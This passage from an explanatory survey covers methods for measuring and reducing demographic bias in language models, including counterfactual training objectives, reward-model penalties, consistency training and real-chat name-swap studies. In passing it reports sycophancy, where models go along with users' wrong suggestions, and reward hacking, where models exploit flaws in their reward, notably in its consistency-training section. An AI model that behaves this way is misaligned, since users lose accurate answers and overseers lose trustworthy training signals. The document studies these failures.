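Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, followed the effect through to the language model. They start with two prompts, x and x′, that make the same request and differ only in a demographic description. Let H(Y) stand for the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone of a response Y. The model is counterfactually invariant if

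P(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ P(H(Y) = h | x′) for every h

Like any test on prompt pairs, this leaves out the points that Nadia loses through her shorter career.

The condition should apply only where the attribute is irrelevant, so each pair of prompts has a label:

| Label | What a good model does | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Gives the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions for a Black or white user | 1,737 |
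| Dependent | Uses the attribute | Notable female or male film-makers | 379 |
| Agnostic | Either | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

One language model wrote the 2,582 pairs and another labelled them, following a policy that Demir and colleagues developed with domain experts. Each pair compares either Black with white or female with male. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that labelling the pairs involves contestable claims about when demographics should matter, much as declaring a causal path permitted does.

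### Why rewards for two prompts are not comparable

No program can compute H for arbitrary text, so Demir and colleagues use the reward as a stand-in. But a reward model learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt. Scores of 5 and 3 predict that people will choose the first response 88% of the time, and so do scores of 105 and 103. If a woman's answer scores 5 and a man's scores 4, the man's answer may be worse, or the reward model may give lower scores to every response to his prompt.

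GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in the study, avoids this problem by sampling a group of responses to one prompt and reinforcing those that score above the group's average. It therefore never compares the answers to the two prompts.

To see what the reward model contributes, Demir and colleagues took responses that mentioned no race or gender and scored each one under both prompts. The text was identical, so any difference in score came from the prompt.

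| Comparison | Average difference | Share of responses with a higher score under the white or male prompt | Difference for responses written for the white or male prompt | Difference for responses written for the Black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White minus Black | +0.243 | 69.0% | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Male minus female | +0.236 | 73.8% | +0.379 | +0.088 |

The average differences are harmless under GRPO, because a bonus shared by every response to a prompt also raises the group's average. In the last two columns, responses written for men gained 0.379 from the male prompt, while responses written for women gained only 0.088. Half the difference between these numbers, about 0.15, is a bonus for answering the prompt that a response was written for. The corresponding figure for race is 0.09. GRPO reinforces this bonus, because it differs between responses to the same prompt.

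A bonus of 0.15 is small. Between two otherwise equal answers, the reward model would predict that people choose the tailored one 54% of the time. But reinforcement learning can amplify a small preference over many updates. Responses mentioning race or gender were left out, so the remaining responses in the last two columns may not come from the same mix of requests.

### Four ways to connect the two prompts

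Demir and colleagues tried four training objectives. Three use rewards from both prompts, and two of those three also use a program τ that swaps demographic words in a response. For example, τ turns "she can call her doctor" into "he can call his doctor", but it doesn't change phrases such as "White House".

- **Response Matching** penalises differences between the next-token probabilities under the two prompts. It also punishes harmless differences, such as a pronoun.
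- **Reward Symmetrization** scores a response y to x under both prompts and averages r(x, y) and r(x′, τ(y)). A response with scores of 10 and 2 still beats one with scores of 5 and 5.
- **Reward Expectation Matching** penalises the squared difference between the average rewards of the two sets of responses. That difference may only reflect the two scales.
- **Transformed Reward Expectation Matching** compares both sets of responses under the same prompt, which removes the problem of scale.

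The derivation of the last objective starts from two gaps. With y for a response to x and y′ for a response to x′,

δ = E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))]

δ′ = E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))]

If x is the woman's prompt, δ asks whether the answers written for her score better than the man's answers rewritten for her. A constant that the reward model adds to every score under x cancels. The objective is to minimise ½δ² + ½δ′², and the steps from there to a reward for each response are:

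1. Differentiate, which gives δ∇δ + δ′∇δ′. Responses to x appear in the first term of δ and the second term of δ′, so their part of the gradient is δ∇E[r(x, y)] − δ′∇E[r(x′, τ(y))].
2. Apply the standard identity ∇E[f(y)] = E[f(y) ∇log π(y | x)], where π(y | x) is the language model's probability of writing y. Each response then has the weight δ r(x, y) − δ′ r(x′, τ(y)).
3. Reverse the sign, because training should make the gaps smaller, and multiply by a strength α.
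4. Subtract the group's average from each reward, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Estimate the averages without the response in question, so that it doesn't influence the gap that multiplies its own reward.

The result is an extra reward for each response to x:

α × [−δ × (r(x, y) − average) + δ′ × (r(x′, τ(y)) − average)]

For responses to x′, the roles of the two prompts are swapped. Suppose δ is 1, δ′ is 2 and α is 0.1, the value used in the main experiments. A response that scores 2 above average under the woman's prompt and 1 below average under the man's gets 0.1 × (−2 − 2) = −0.4. A response that scores 1 above average under both gets 0.1 × (−1 + 2) = +0.1. The objective therefore favours answers that would also suit the other person.

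Two sets of responses can differ in content even when the gaps are zero. If the model told women to open a savings account and men to buy shares, and the reward model scored both kinds of advice equally under both prompts, training on the objective would not correct this difference.

### What training changed

Demir and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. They first fine-tuned it on 10,000 requests in conversations that never mentioned a person, to keep its initial demographic bias low. They then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on invariant pairs, with and without each remedy, and tested every model on pairs not used in training.

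Ordinary GRPO raised the reward model's helpfulness scores but widened demographic differences. It ended with the largest gap on DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions and the lowest accuracy on the difference-awareness questions where groups should get equal treatment. Three language models also judged the open-ended answers, and ordinary GRPO scored lowest on all four criteria: substance, assumed capability, tone, and the absence of unprompted remarks about demographics.

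The remedies made the model about as helpful as ordinary GRPO did, with smaller losses of even-handedness, but none kept it as even-handed as it was at the start. The transformed objective got the highest scores from the judges. The starting model was also unhelpful, so training partly taught it to give answers with enough content to be worth tailoring. Comparing the remedies with ordinary GRPO is therefore cleaner than comparing them with the starting model, because all the runs started from the same model and ended with similar rewards.

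The DiscrimEval gap is a difference in log-odds, which can grow without any increase in unequal treatment. Suppose the log-odds of a yes are 1.0 for one group and 1.2 for another, and training makes the model more decisive by doubling both. The gap doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, but the probabilities go from 73% and 77% to 88% and 92%, so the difference between them hardly changes. Likewise, a remedy could shrink the gap by making the model less decisive. Reporting the probabilities and a paraphrase baseline as well would help to distinguish changes in unequal treatment from changes in decisiveness.

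### Multiple-choice tests and open answers disagree

Response Matching did well on the multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but trailed in open-ended answers. In one example, a white user and a Black user asked how to reach a long-term savings goal. The model told both that race doesn't determine success. It then gave the white user ordinary financial advice, but referred the Black user to Black-led institutions and churches and cited a series of dubious statistics about Black savers. The divergence between the next-token probabilities was only 0.005. This measure compares the model's predictions under the two prompts, given the same answer text so far, and averages over every token, so the few tokens that change what an answer goes on to say have little effect on it.

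BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups, did not detect the problem. Every trained model, including the one that used ordinary GRPO, was more accurate than the starting model when the question had a clear answer and less biased when it didn't. An auditor who used only BBQ would have concluded that ordinary GRPO made the model fairer.

The judges' scores also have weaknesses. On invariant pairs, all three judges gave the same score 81% of the time, but mostly because nearly all scores were high. Agreement corrected for chance was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Each judge also saw one response at a time and had to predict how it would assess the same response for the other group. A judge can detect a stereotype this way, but will miss cases where the two groups get different advice and each answer looks reasonable on its own.

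Demir and colleagues also trained on a mixture in which they applied the transformed objective only to the invariant pairs. The judges still rated it above ordinary GRPO on those pairs, and answers that should depend on the attribute kept their quality. But the DiscrimEval gap was as large as under ordinary GRPO, and the model correctly answered fewer of the difference-awareness questions where groups should be treated differently. Some of the improvement on invariant pairs may therefore have come with a loss of legitimate distinctions.

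### Penalties on the reward model

Another approach is to correct the reward model before using it to train a language model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add the marginal and conditional penalties that Veitch and colleagues developed for text classifiers. The marginal penalty compares the rewards for short and long answers, for example. The conditional penalty makes the same comparison separately for the responses people chose and those they rejected. As with the classifiers, a penalty of zero doesn't guarantee invariance.

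To test sycophancy, Wang and colleagues put the phrase "Yes, you are right" in front of the chosen response in 80% of cases and the rejected one in 20%. They then trained Llama 3 8B with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 93% of the prompts. The marginal penalty reduced this share to 63% and the conditional penalty reduced it to 20%. This order makes sense because the phrase was added according to the label, and the conditional penalty is the correct one for this anti-causal structure.

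The measure is lenient, since a prompt would count as a success even if 49 of its 50 answers contained the phrase. In these prompts the user's suggested answer was correct, so "Yes, you are right" was true. The experiment shows that the penalty can weaken a verbal habit, but not that the model would contradict a user who was wrong.

These are gains in robustness, as are the results on length, where stronger penalties made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. Such gains can come with a loss of accuracy. In a test with film reviews that mentioned music, acting or comedy, the conditional penalty made the model rely less on those topics but lowered its average accuracy from 74% to 58%.

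Wang and colleagues also applied the penalties to demographic terms, which makes the method a fairness measure. The DiscrimEval figures below are average effects of gender, race and age, so lower is better:

| Training | Attribute stated | Attribute implied |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.007 | 0.334 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.018 | 0.224 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.158 |
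| Marginal penalty | 0.009 | 0.107 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning increased the effects of stated attributes here but reduced the larger effects of implied ones. Demir and colleagues' finding that it widens gaps therefore does not always hold, and may depend on the starting model and the reward model. The conditional penalty failed on implied gender, raising its effect from 0.181 to 0.264, which the averages do not show.

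Newer methods for reward models mostly aim for robustness. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add training pairs that differ mainly in irrelevant features, such as formatting, and label them as ties. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) instead rewards responses that fit the intention behind the prompt, and improves accuracy on a standard test of reward models by 3.6%.

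### Equal accuracy for each group

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) deals only with fairness between demographic groups. Its method, FARO, constrains how well the reward model predicts the choices of people in each group. The parity constraint requires the average probability that the model gives to the chosen response to be nearly equal across groups. A second version applies equalized odds. A third, which the paper calls counterfactual fairness, requires parity among people who share a permitted attribute, such as age.

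The third version compares different people of the same age, so it isn't counterfactual in Kusner and colleagues' sense. None of the versions requires similar answers. A reward model could agree with human choices 80% of the time for both men and women while rewarding encouragement in answers to women and technical detail in answers to men.

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of preferences grouped by people's demographic characteristics, and used them to pick answers to BBQ's ambiguous questions. For Gemma 2 2B, the bias score fell from 14.7 to 6.8 with parity, 13.0 with equalized odds and 10.6 with the third constraint, while accuracy barely changed. The baseline was the original language model, so some of the improvement may come from training on PRISM rather than from the constraints.

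They also present a theorem that a language model trained with the fair reward will be at least as fair as one trained with an unconstrained reward, apart from a small error term. The benchmark experiments don't test this because they used the reward model to choose among existing answers, not to train the language model.

### Consistency training

Consistency training needs no reward model. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, take a question the model can answer and add a sentence in which the user favours a wrong option. They compare two ways of teaching the model to ignore that sentence:

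- **Matching outputs:** the model answers the clean question, and then learns to give the same answer to the version with the opinion.
- **Matching activations:** the model learns to process the shared part of both prompts in the same way, by reducing the squared distance between its activations.

Matching outputs and matching activations reduced sycophancy by similar amounts across four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Matching outputs did not lower accuracy on the unaltered questions. In Gemma 2 2B, copying activations from the unaltered question into the run with the wrong suggestion raised the share of questions on which the model resisted the suggestion from 49% to 86%, but training the model to produce those activations raised it to only 64%. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a clearer difference between the approaches in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*,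 where methods that match internal states reduced sycophancy much more than matching outputs did across five open models.

Consistency training helps make models robust, and it is well suited to reducing sycophancy because deleting the user's opinion from a prompt leaves a natural question with a known answer. Race and gender are harder to handle this way. A prompt that mentions neither may not be neutral, and the model is trained to repeat any bias in its answer to that prompt for every group. Irpan and colleagues say that consistency training assumes the model already behaves well on the prompt without the irrelevant attribute, and that it might teach a model to ignore too much.

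The first of these risks is real, since a model can become more consistent by making the same errors more often. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods to 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward, but made sycophancy worse.

### Blending in a masked prompt

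COFT leaves the model's weights alone and changes how it picks each token. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, replace sensitive words in the prompt with a neutral marker and run the model on both versions. With z for the scores that the network gives to possible next tokens, they use

z_mixed = (1 − λ) × z_original + λ × z_masked

A filter then removes tokens that are too improbable under either the mixed or the masked scores.

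If masking makes Nadia's and Daniel's prompts identical, the second term is the same for both, so the difference in log-odds at that step shrinks to 1 − λ times its original size. With λ = 0.6, about the value that tuning selected, 40% of the gap remains. Setting λ to 1 would remove the whole gap, but the model would then answer only the masked prompt, even when the attribute was relevant.

With LLaMA 2 13B, COFT lowered the rate of biased answers on BBQ from 27% to 14% and narrowed the gap between groups in a hiring dataset from 18.4 to 11.8 percentage points. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 47.9% to 47.5%, and generation was about 10% slower. On average over six bias tests, the mixing contributed more to the improvement than the filter did.

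COFT also provides a statistical guarantee that its filter will keep the correct next token at least 90% of the time, provided that new prompts resemble the held-out text Fayyazi and colleagues used to set the filter's threshold. This guarantee limits the damage to good answers but does not limit how much bias remains, since even a filter that let every token through would meet it. The guarantee applies to only one token at a time. The simplest bound for a whole answer adds up the 10% risk for each token, so it reaches 100% and becomes useless after ten tokens.

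The method is a fairness measure, but it works only on words that a person or program has identified as sensitive. If it masks Nadia's name but leaves her membership of a women's chess club, the two prompts still differ.

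## Evidence from real conversations and workplace records

Researchers or language models wrote most of the prompts in the experiments so far. Unless people's own requests resemble these prompts, the failure rates measured on them are not a reliable estimate of how often people encounter the failures.

### Short tests and longer answers

Many standard bias tests examine a single word of output. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) checked whether these "trick tests" predict gender stereotypes in longer texts that people might request. One short test gives the model a sentence in which a physician hires a secretary "because he was overwhelmed with clients", and asks who "he" is. Another gives it a fragment such as "accountant is" and compares how likely male and female words are to come next. For the longer texts, the model writes a bedtime story about a child who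 grows up to be an accountant, a profile of an imaginary product user, or a paragraph for someone learning English.

The study used three measures. For the longer texts, let m and f be the shares of texts about men and about women for one occupation. Neutrality is the average of |m − f| over all occupations, and skew is the average of m − f. Stereotype is the average share of texts that match the occupation's majority sex, minus the share that do not. The list has 20 mostly male and 20 mostly female occupations, so two very different models can get the same neutrality score:

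| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every character matches the majority sex | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Every character is a woman | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Across nine models, the short tests had no significant correlation with the same measures on longer texts. The model that was least biased on a short test was also the least biased on longer texts no more often than chance. An earlier version by Lum and colleagues (2024) gives an example with three sizes of Llama 2. The middle size was the least biased on all three short measures, but on only two of the nine combinations of measure and longer task, while a random choice would be right on three on average. Results on one longer task did not predict results on another either, so a single realistic test can't replace testing each use.

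With only nine models, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. But a developer would need evidence of a strong relationship to rely on a short test.

These longer tasks are only partly realistic, because Lum and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves. They call for more public data on how people use language models. The prompts also contain no information about the user, so the results show which characters a model invents, not how it treats its users.

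### Changing the user's name in real chats

OpenAI researchers used records of real use to study how ChatGPT treats its users. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) defines first-person fairness as fairness towards the person using the chatbot, rather than people it assesses. The paper suggests that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

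ChatGPT can learn a user's name through its memory feature or through custom instructions, a profile that the user writes. At the time, it had access to a name in about 15% of chats. The researchers changed the name as follows:

1. Take the first message of a real chat and remove personal information. Later messages are left out because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else.
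2. Generate replies as if the user had various names, drawing two at random from each demographic group.
3. Show a pair of replies to another language model, GPT-4o, without revealing who received which. Ask whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype and, if so, which way round. Ask again with the replies in the opposite order.
4. Calculate how often the actual assignment matches the stereotype, and subtract how often it reverses it.

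The rater doesn't see the names because, when it did, it labeled almost any difference harmful, often even after the researchers swapped the groups.

The subtraction in step 4 removes differences that arise by chance. Suppose a user asks for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model chooses each meaning half the time regardless of the user's name, then in a quarter of pairs the woman will get teaching projects and the man engineering projects. In another quarter the reverse will happen, so the net rate is zero. In ChatGPT's actual replies, how often it chose each meaning did depend on the name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers asked for "some" projects instead of "5".

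The net rate also helps with the problem that baseline edits address. If a model reacts to any change of name, but in no consistent direction, the forward and reverse rates should be about equal. In GPT-4o mini, the reverse rate was about a tenth of the forward rate across tasks, so most of the stereotyped differences followed the gender of the name.

Using a model as the rater also limited how much private text people had to read. The model processed 1.1 million prompts from paying ChatGPT users, and the researchers published only aggregate figures and general descriptions. The chats shown to human raters and the published examples came from two public collections. Outsiders can't reproduce the main results without the private data, but OpenAI published the instructions needed to simulate a user profile and run similar tests.

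### How often the replies differed

On randomly chosen English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models, exceeded 2% when users asked for a story, while the other five stayed below 1% on every task. All six models are now old, and these figures date from 2024. The quality of GPT-4o mini's replies, including their accuracy and clarity, did not differ significantly by gender or race.

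A rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 stereotyped differences per million chats in which the model knows the user's name. No user could detect this from their own chats, since they see only the replies to their own name.

GPT-4o mini's rates were about twice as high when the name came from memory as when it came from custom instructions.

Eloundou and colleagues also found that biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller in the final models than before reinforcement learning. But in Demir and colleagues' small model, ordinary reinforcement learning widened demographic differences.

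All these rates rely on GPT-4o's judgement. To check it, the researchers compared its ratings with the average ratings of people recruited online:

| Judgement | Correlation with people | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotype | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian–White stereotype | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black–White stereotype | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic–White stereotype | 0.34 | 42% |
| Which reply uses simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |
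| Which reply uses more technical terms | 0.67 | 76% |

The gender results are therefore the most reliable. GPT-4o generally gave lower ratings for racial stereotypes than for gender stereotypes, but it may have missed some racial stereotypes that people would notice. Eloundou and colleagues report that models from other developers did not agree with human raters substantially better than GPT-4o did. That is true for gender, but on Hispanic–White stereotypes, Llama 3.1 405B's ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, twice GPT-4o's.

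Even for gender, the check used only 50 pairs of replies, which the researchers chose to cover the whole range of ratings. In real chats nearly every pair is harmless, so the estimated rate depends heavily on how often the rater flags a harmless pair. Fifty pairs are too few to measure an error rate near 0.1%. The subtraction cancels these false flags only if they are equally common in both directions.

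The researchers also used GPT-4o to look for subtler patterns, such as simpler language in replies to women. It proposed features from small batches of chats, merged the duplicates and then checked each feature on thousands of pairs. With so many pairs, a difference of less than one percentage point can be statistically significant even if no reader would notice it. GPT-4o's ratings were also overconfident. It rated one of two corrections to the sentence "I are to finish this" as certainly simpler, but 55% of people chose the other. Eloundou and colleagues treat this part of the study as a proof of concept.

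### What a name can stand for

In a well-known 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out fictitious job applications, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctly Black-sounding names. But language models also associate names with age, religion and nationality. Using many names per group reduces the influence of any one name, but it doesn't help if, for example, the women's names are typical of a younger generation than the men's.

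A person's name is weak evidence of some attributes, such as disability or sexual orientation. A researcher could state these attributes in custom instructions to test how a model responds to an explicit statement.

The test also keeps the user's message the same under every name, although groups may differ in what they write about and how they write. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses biases that arise from these differences. They cite Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 answered less accurately when a profile described the user as having less education or weaker English. The test could therefore find no difference even if the chatbot gave worse help to people who write like Nadia.

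### Grading contact-centre workers

Contact centres also use language models to grade workers' calls with customers, and the grades can affect the workers' pay and promotion. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the worker greeted the customer, and gave a confidence score. They also wrote coaching notes with scores for strengths and for areas to improve.

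The researchers edited the transcripts, or added information to them, along 13 dimensions:

- **Identity:** the worker's gender, ethnicity, religion or disability.
- **Context:** past scores, job title, type of customer, earlier coaching notes, and details such as the time of the call.
- **Style:** directness, politeness, formality and expressions of empathy.

The two measures were the flip rate and the average absolute change in each score. Models' flip rates, averaged over the dimensions, ranged from 5.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. Larger models generally did better, but accuracy was a poor predictor of flip rate. GPT-4o mini answered 79% of questions correctly and had a flip rate of 10.9%, while GPT-5 mini answered 81% correctly and had a flip rate of 6.3%.

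These are some of the flip rates averaged over all 18 models:

| What changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated run) | 3.8% |
| Name suggesting another ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Name suggesting another religion | 6.3% |
| Name and pronouns suggesting another gender | 6.8% |
| Politeness | 6.9% |
| Formality | 7.1% |
| Past scores | 9.0% |
| Name and expressions suggesting another religion | 9.2% |
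| Name and language suggesting another ethnicity | 9.7% |
| Earlier coaching notes | 16.4% |

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that the disparities are systematic, because every kind of edit changed more answers than repeated runs did. This shows that the edits affected the answers, but separating demographic effects from a general sensitivity to wording would require a baseline edit of similar size. The closest thing to one in the study is the change in formality, which flipped slightly more answers than a change of name or gender. Repeated runs are a poor baseline because they don't measure sensitivity to wording. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, never changed its answers when the transcript stayed the same, but changed 13% of them when only the formality did.

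Edits that added expressions, such as a few words of Spanish or "Inshallah", flipped more answers than the change in formality did. They may reveal a bias that names alone do not, but they also add text. An automatic check rejected 20% of the ethnicity and religion edits because the meaning had changed, though people later judged 98% of the remaining edits with such expressions to be equivalent. The check used Claude 4 Sonnet, which also had the lowest flip rate. It may have had an advantage on these edits because it had already removed the pairs it classified as different.

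Neither measure shows which group an edit favours, and that affects how much harm the flips could do. If a worker's name changes 6% of answers in no consistent direction, the errors will tend to average out over hundreds of calls, but if it changes them mostly from yes to no, the worker will have a lower average every month. The researchers also balanced the questions so that half the correct answers were yes. Real questions may be less balanced, so the flip rate in a workplace could be different.

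The clearest result is that adding a remark such as "needs more empathy" to the earlier coaching notes changed the improvement score for the same call by an average of 26 points out of 100. If earlier grades were biased, the notes could carry that bias into new grades, even if the model ignored the worker's name. An employer can prevent this indirect effect by withholding the notes from the model.

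Telling the models to be fair improved consistency only modestly. Karvonen and Marks similarly found that such instructions did not remove models' bias on realistic hiring prompts.

### When users ask for different things

Replaying real messages with different names shows how often a name changes the reply in actual use, at least for the users in the records. But an average over all users can hide differences between groups. Suppose stereotypes appear only in stories, and in 1% of them, and that stories make up 30% of women's chats and 10% of men's. Women would encounter a stereotype in 0.3% of their chats and men in 0.1%, but a study that pooled equal numbers of chats from women and men would report 0.2%.

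Men and women make different requests, so comparing the replies they received would not isolate the effect of the user's name. Suppose a chatbot gives technical answers to 80% of coding questions and 20% of other questions, whatever the user's name. If 40% of men's questions and 20% of women's are about coding, men get technical answers 44% of the time and women 32%. The records would show a 12-point gap even though changing the name has no effect.

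The request is a mediator between the user's sex and the reply. The gap might be harmless if the chatbot is only answering what people ask. It might also come from earlier unfairness, for example if women stopped asking about coding after receiving poor answers. Users who stopped using the chatbot would be missing from later records, which is a form of selection. Men and women who use the service may also differ in age or occupation, so part of the gap could be spurious. The chat logs alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

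These studies also don't show what happened after the model replied. Eloundou and colleagues say they can't determine the real-world effects of the differences they found, and the contact-centre study covers grades but not any later decisions about pay. A developer could learn more by randomly withholding stored names from some chats and comparing what users do next. This would measure the effect of using the name over whole conversations, including the later messages that a replay has to leave out.
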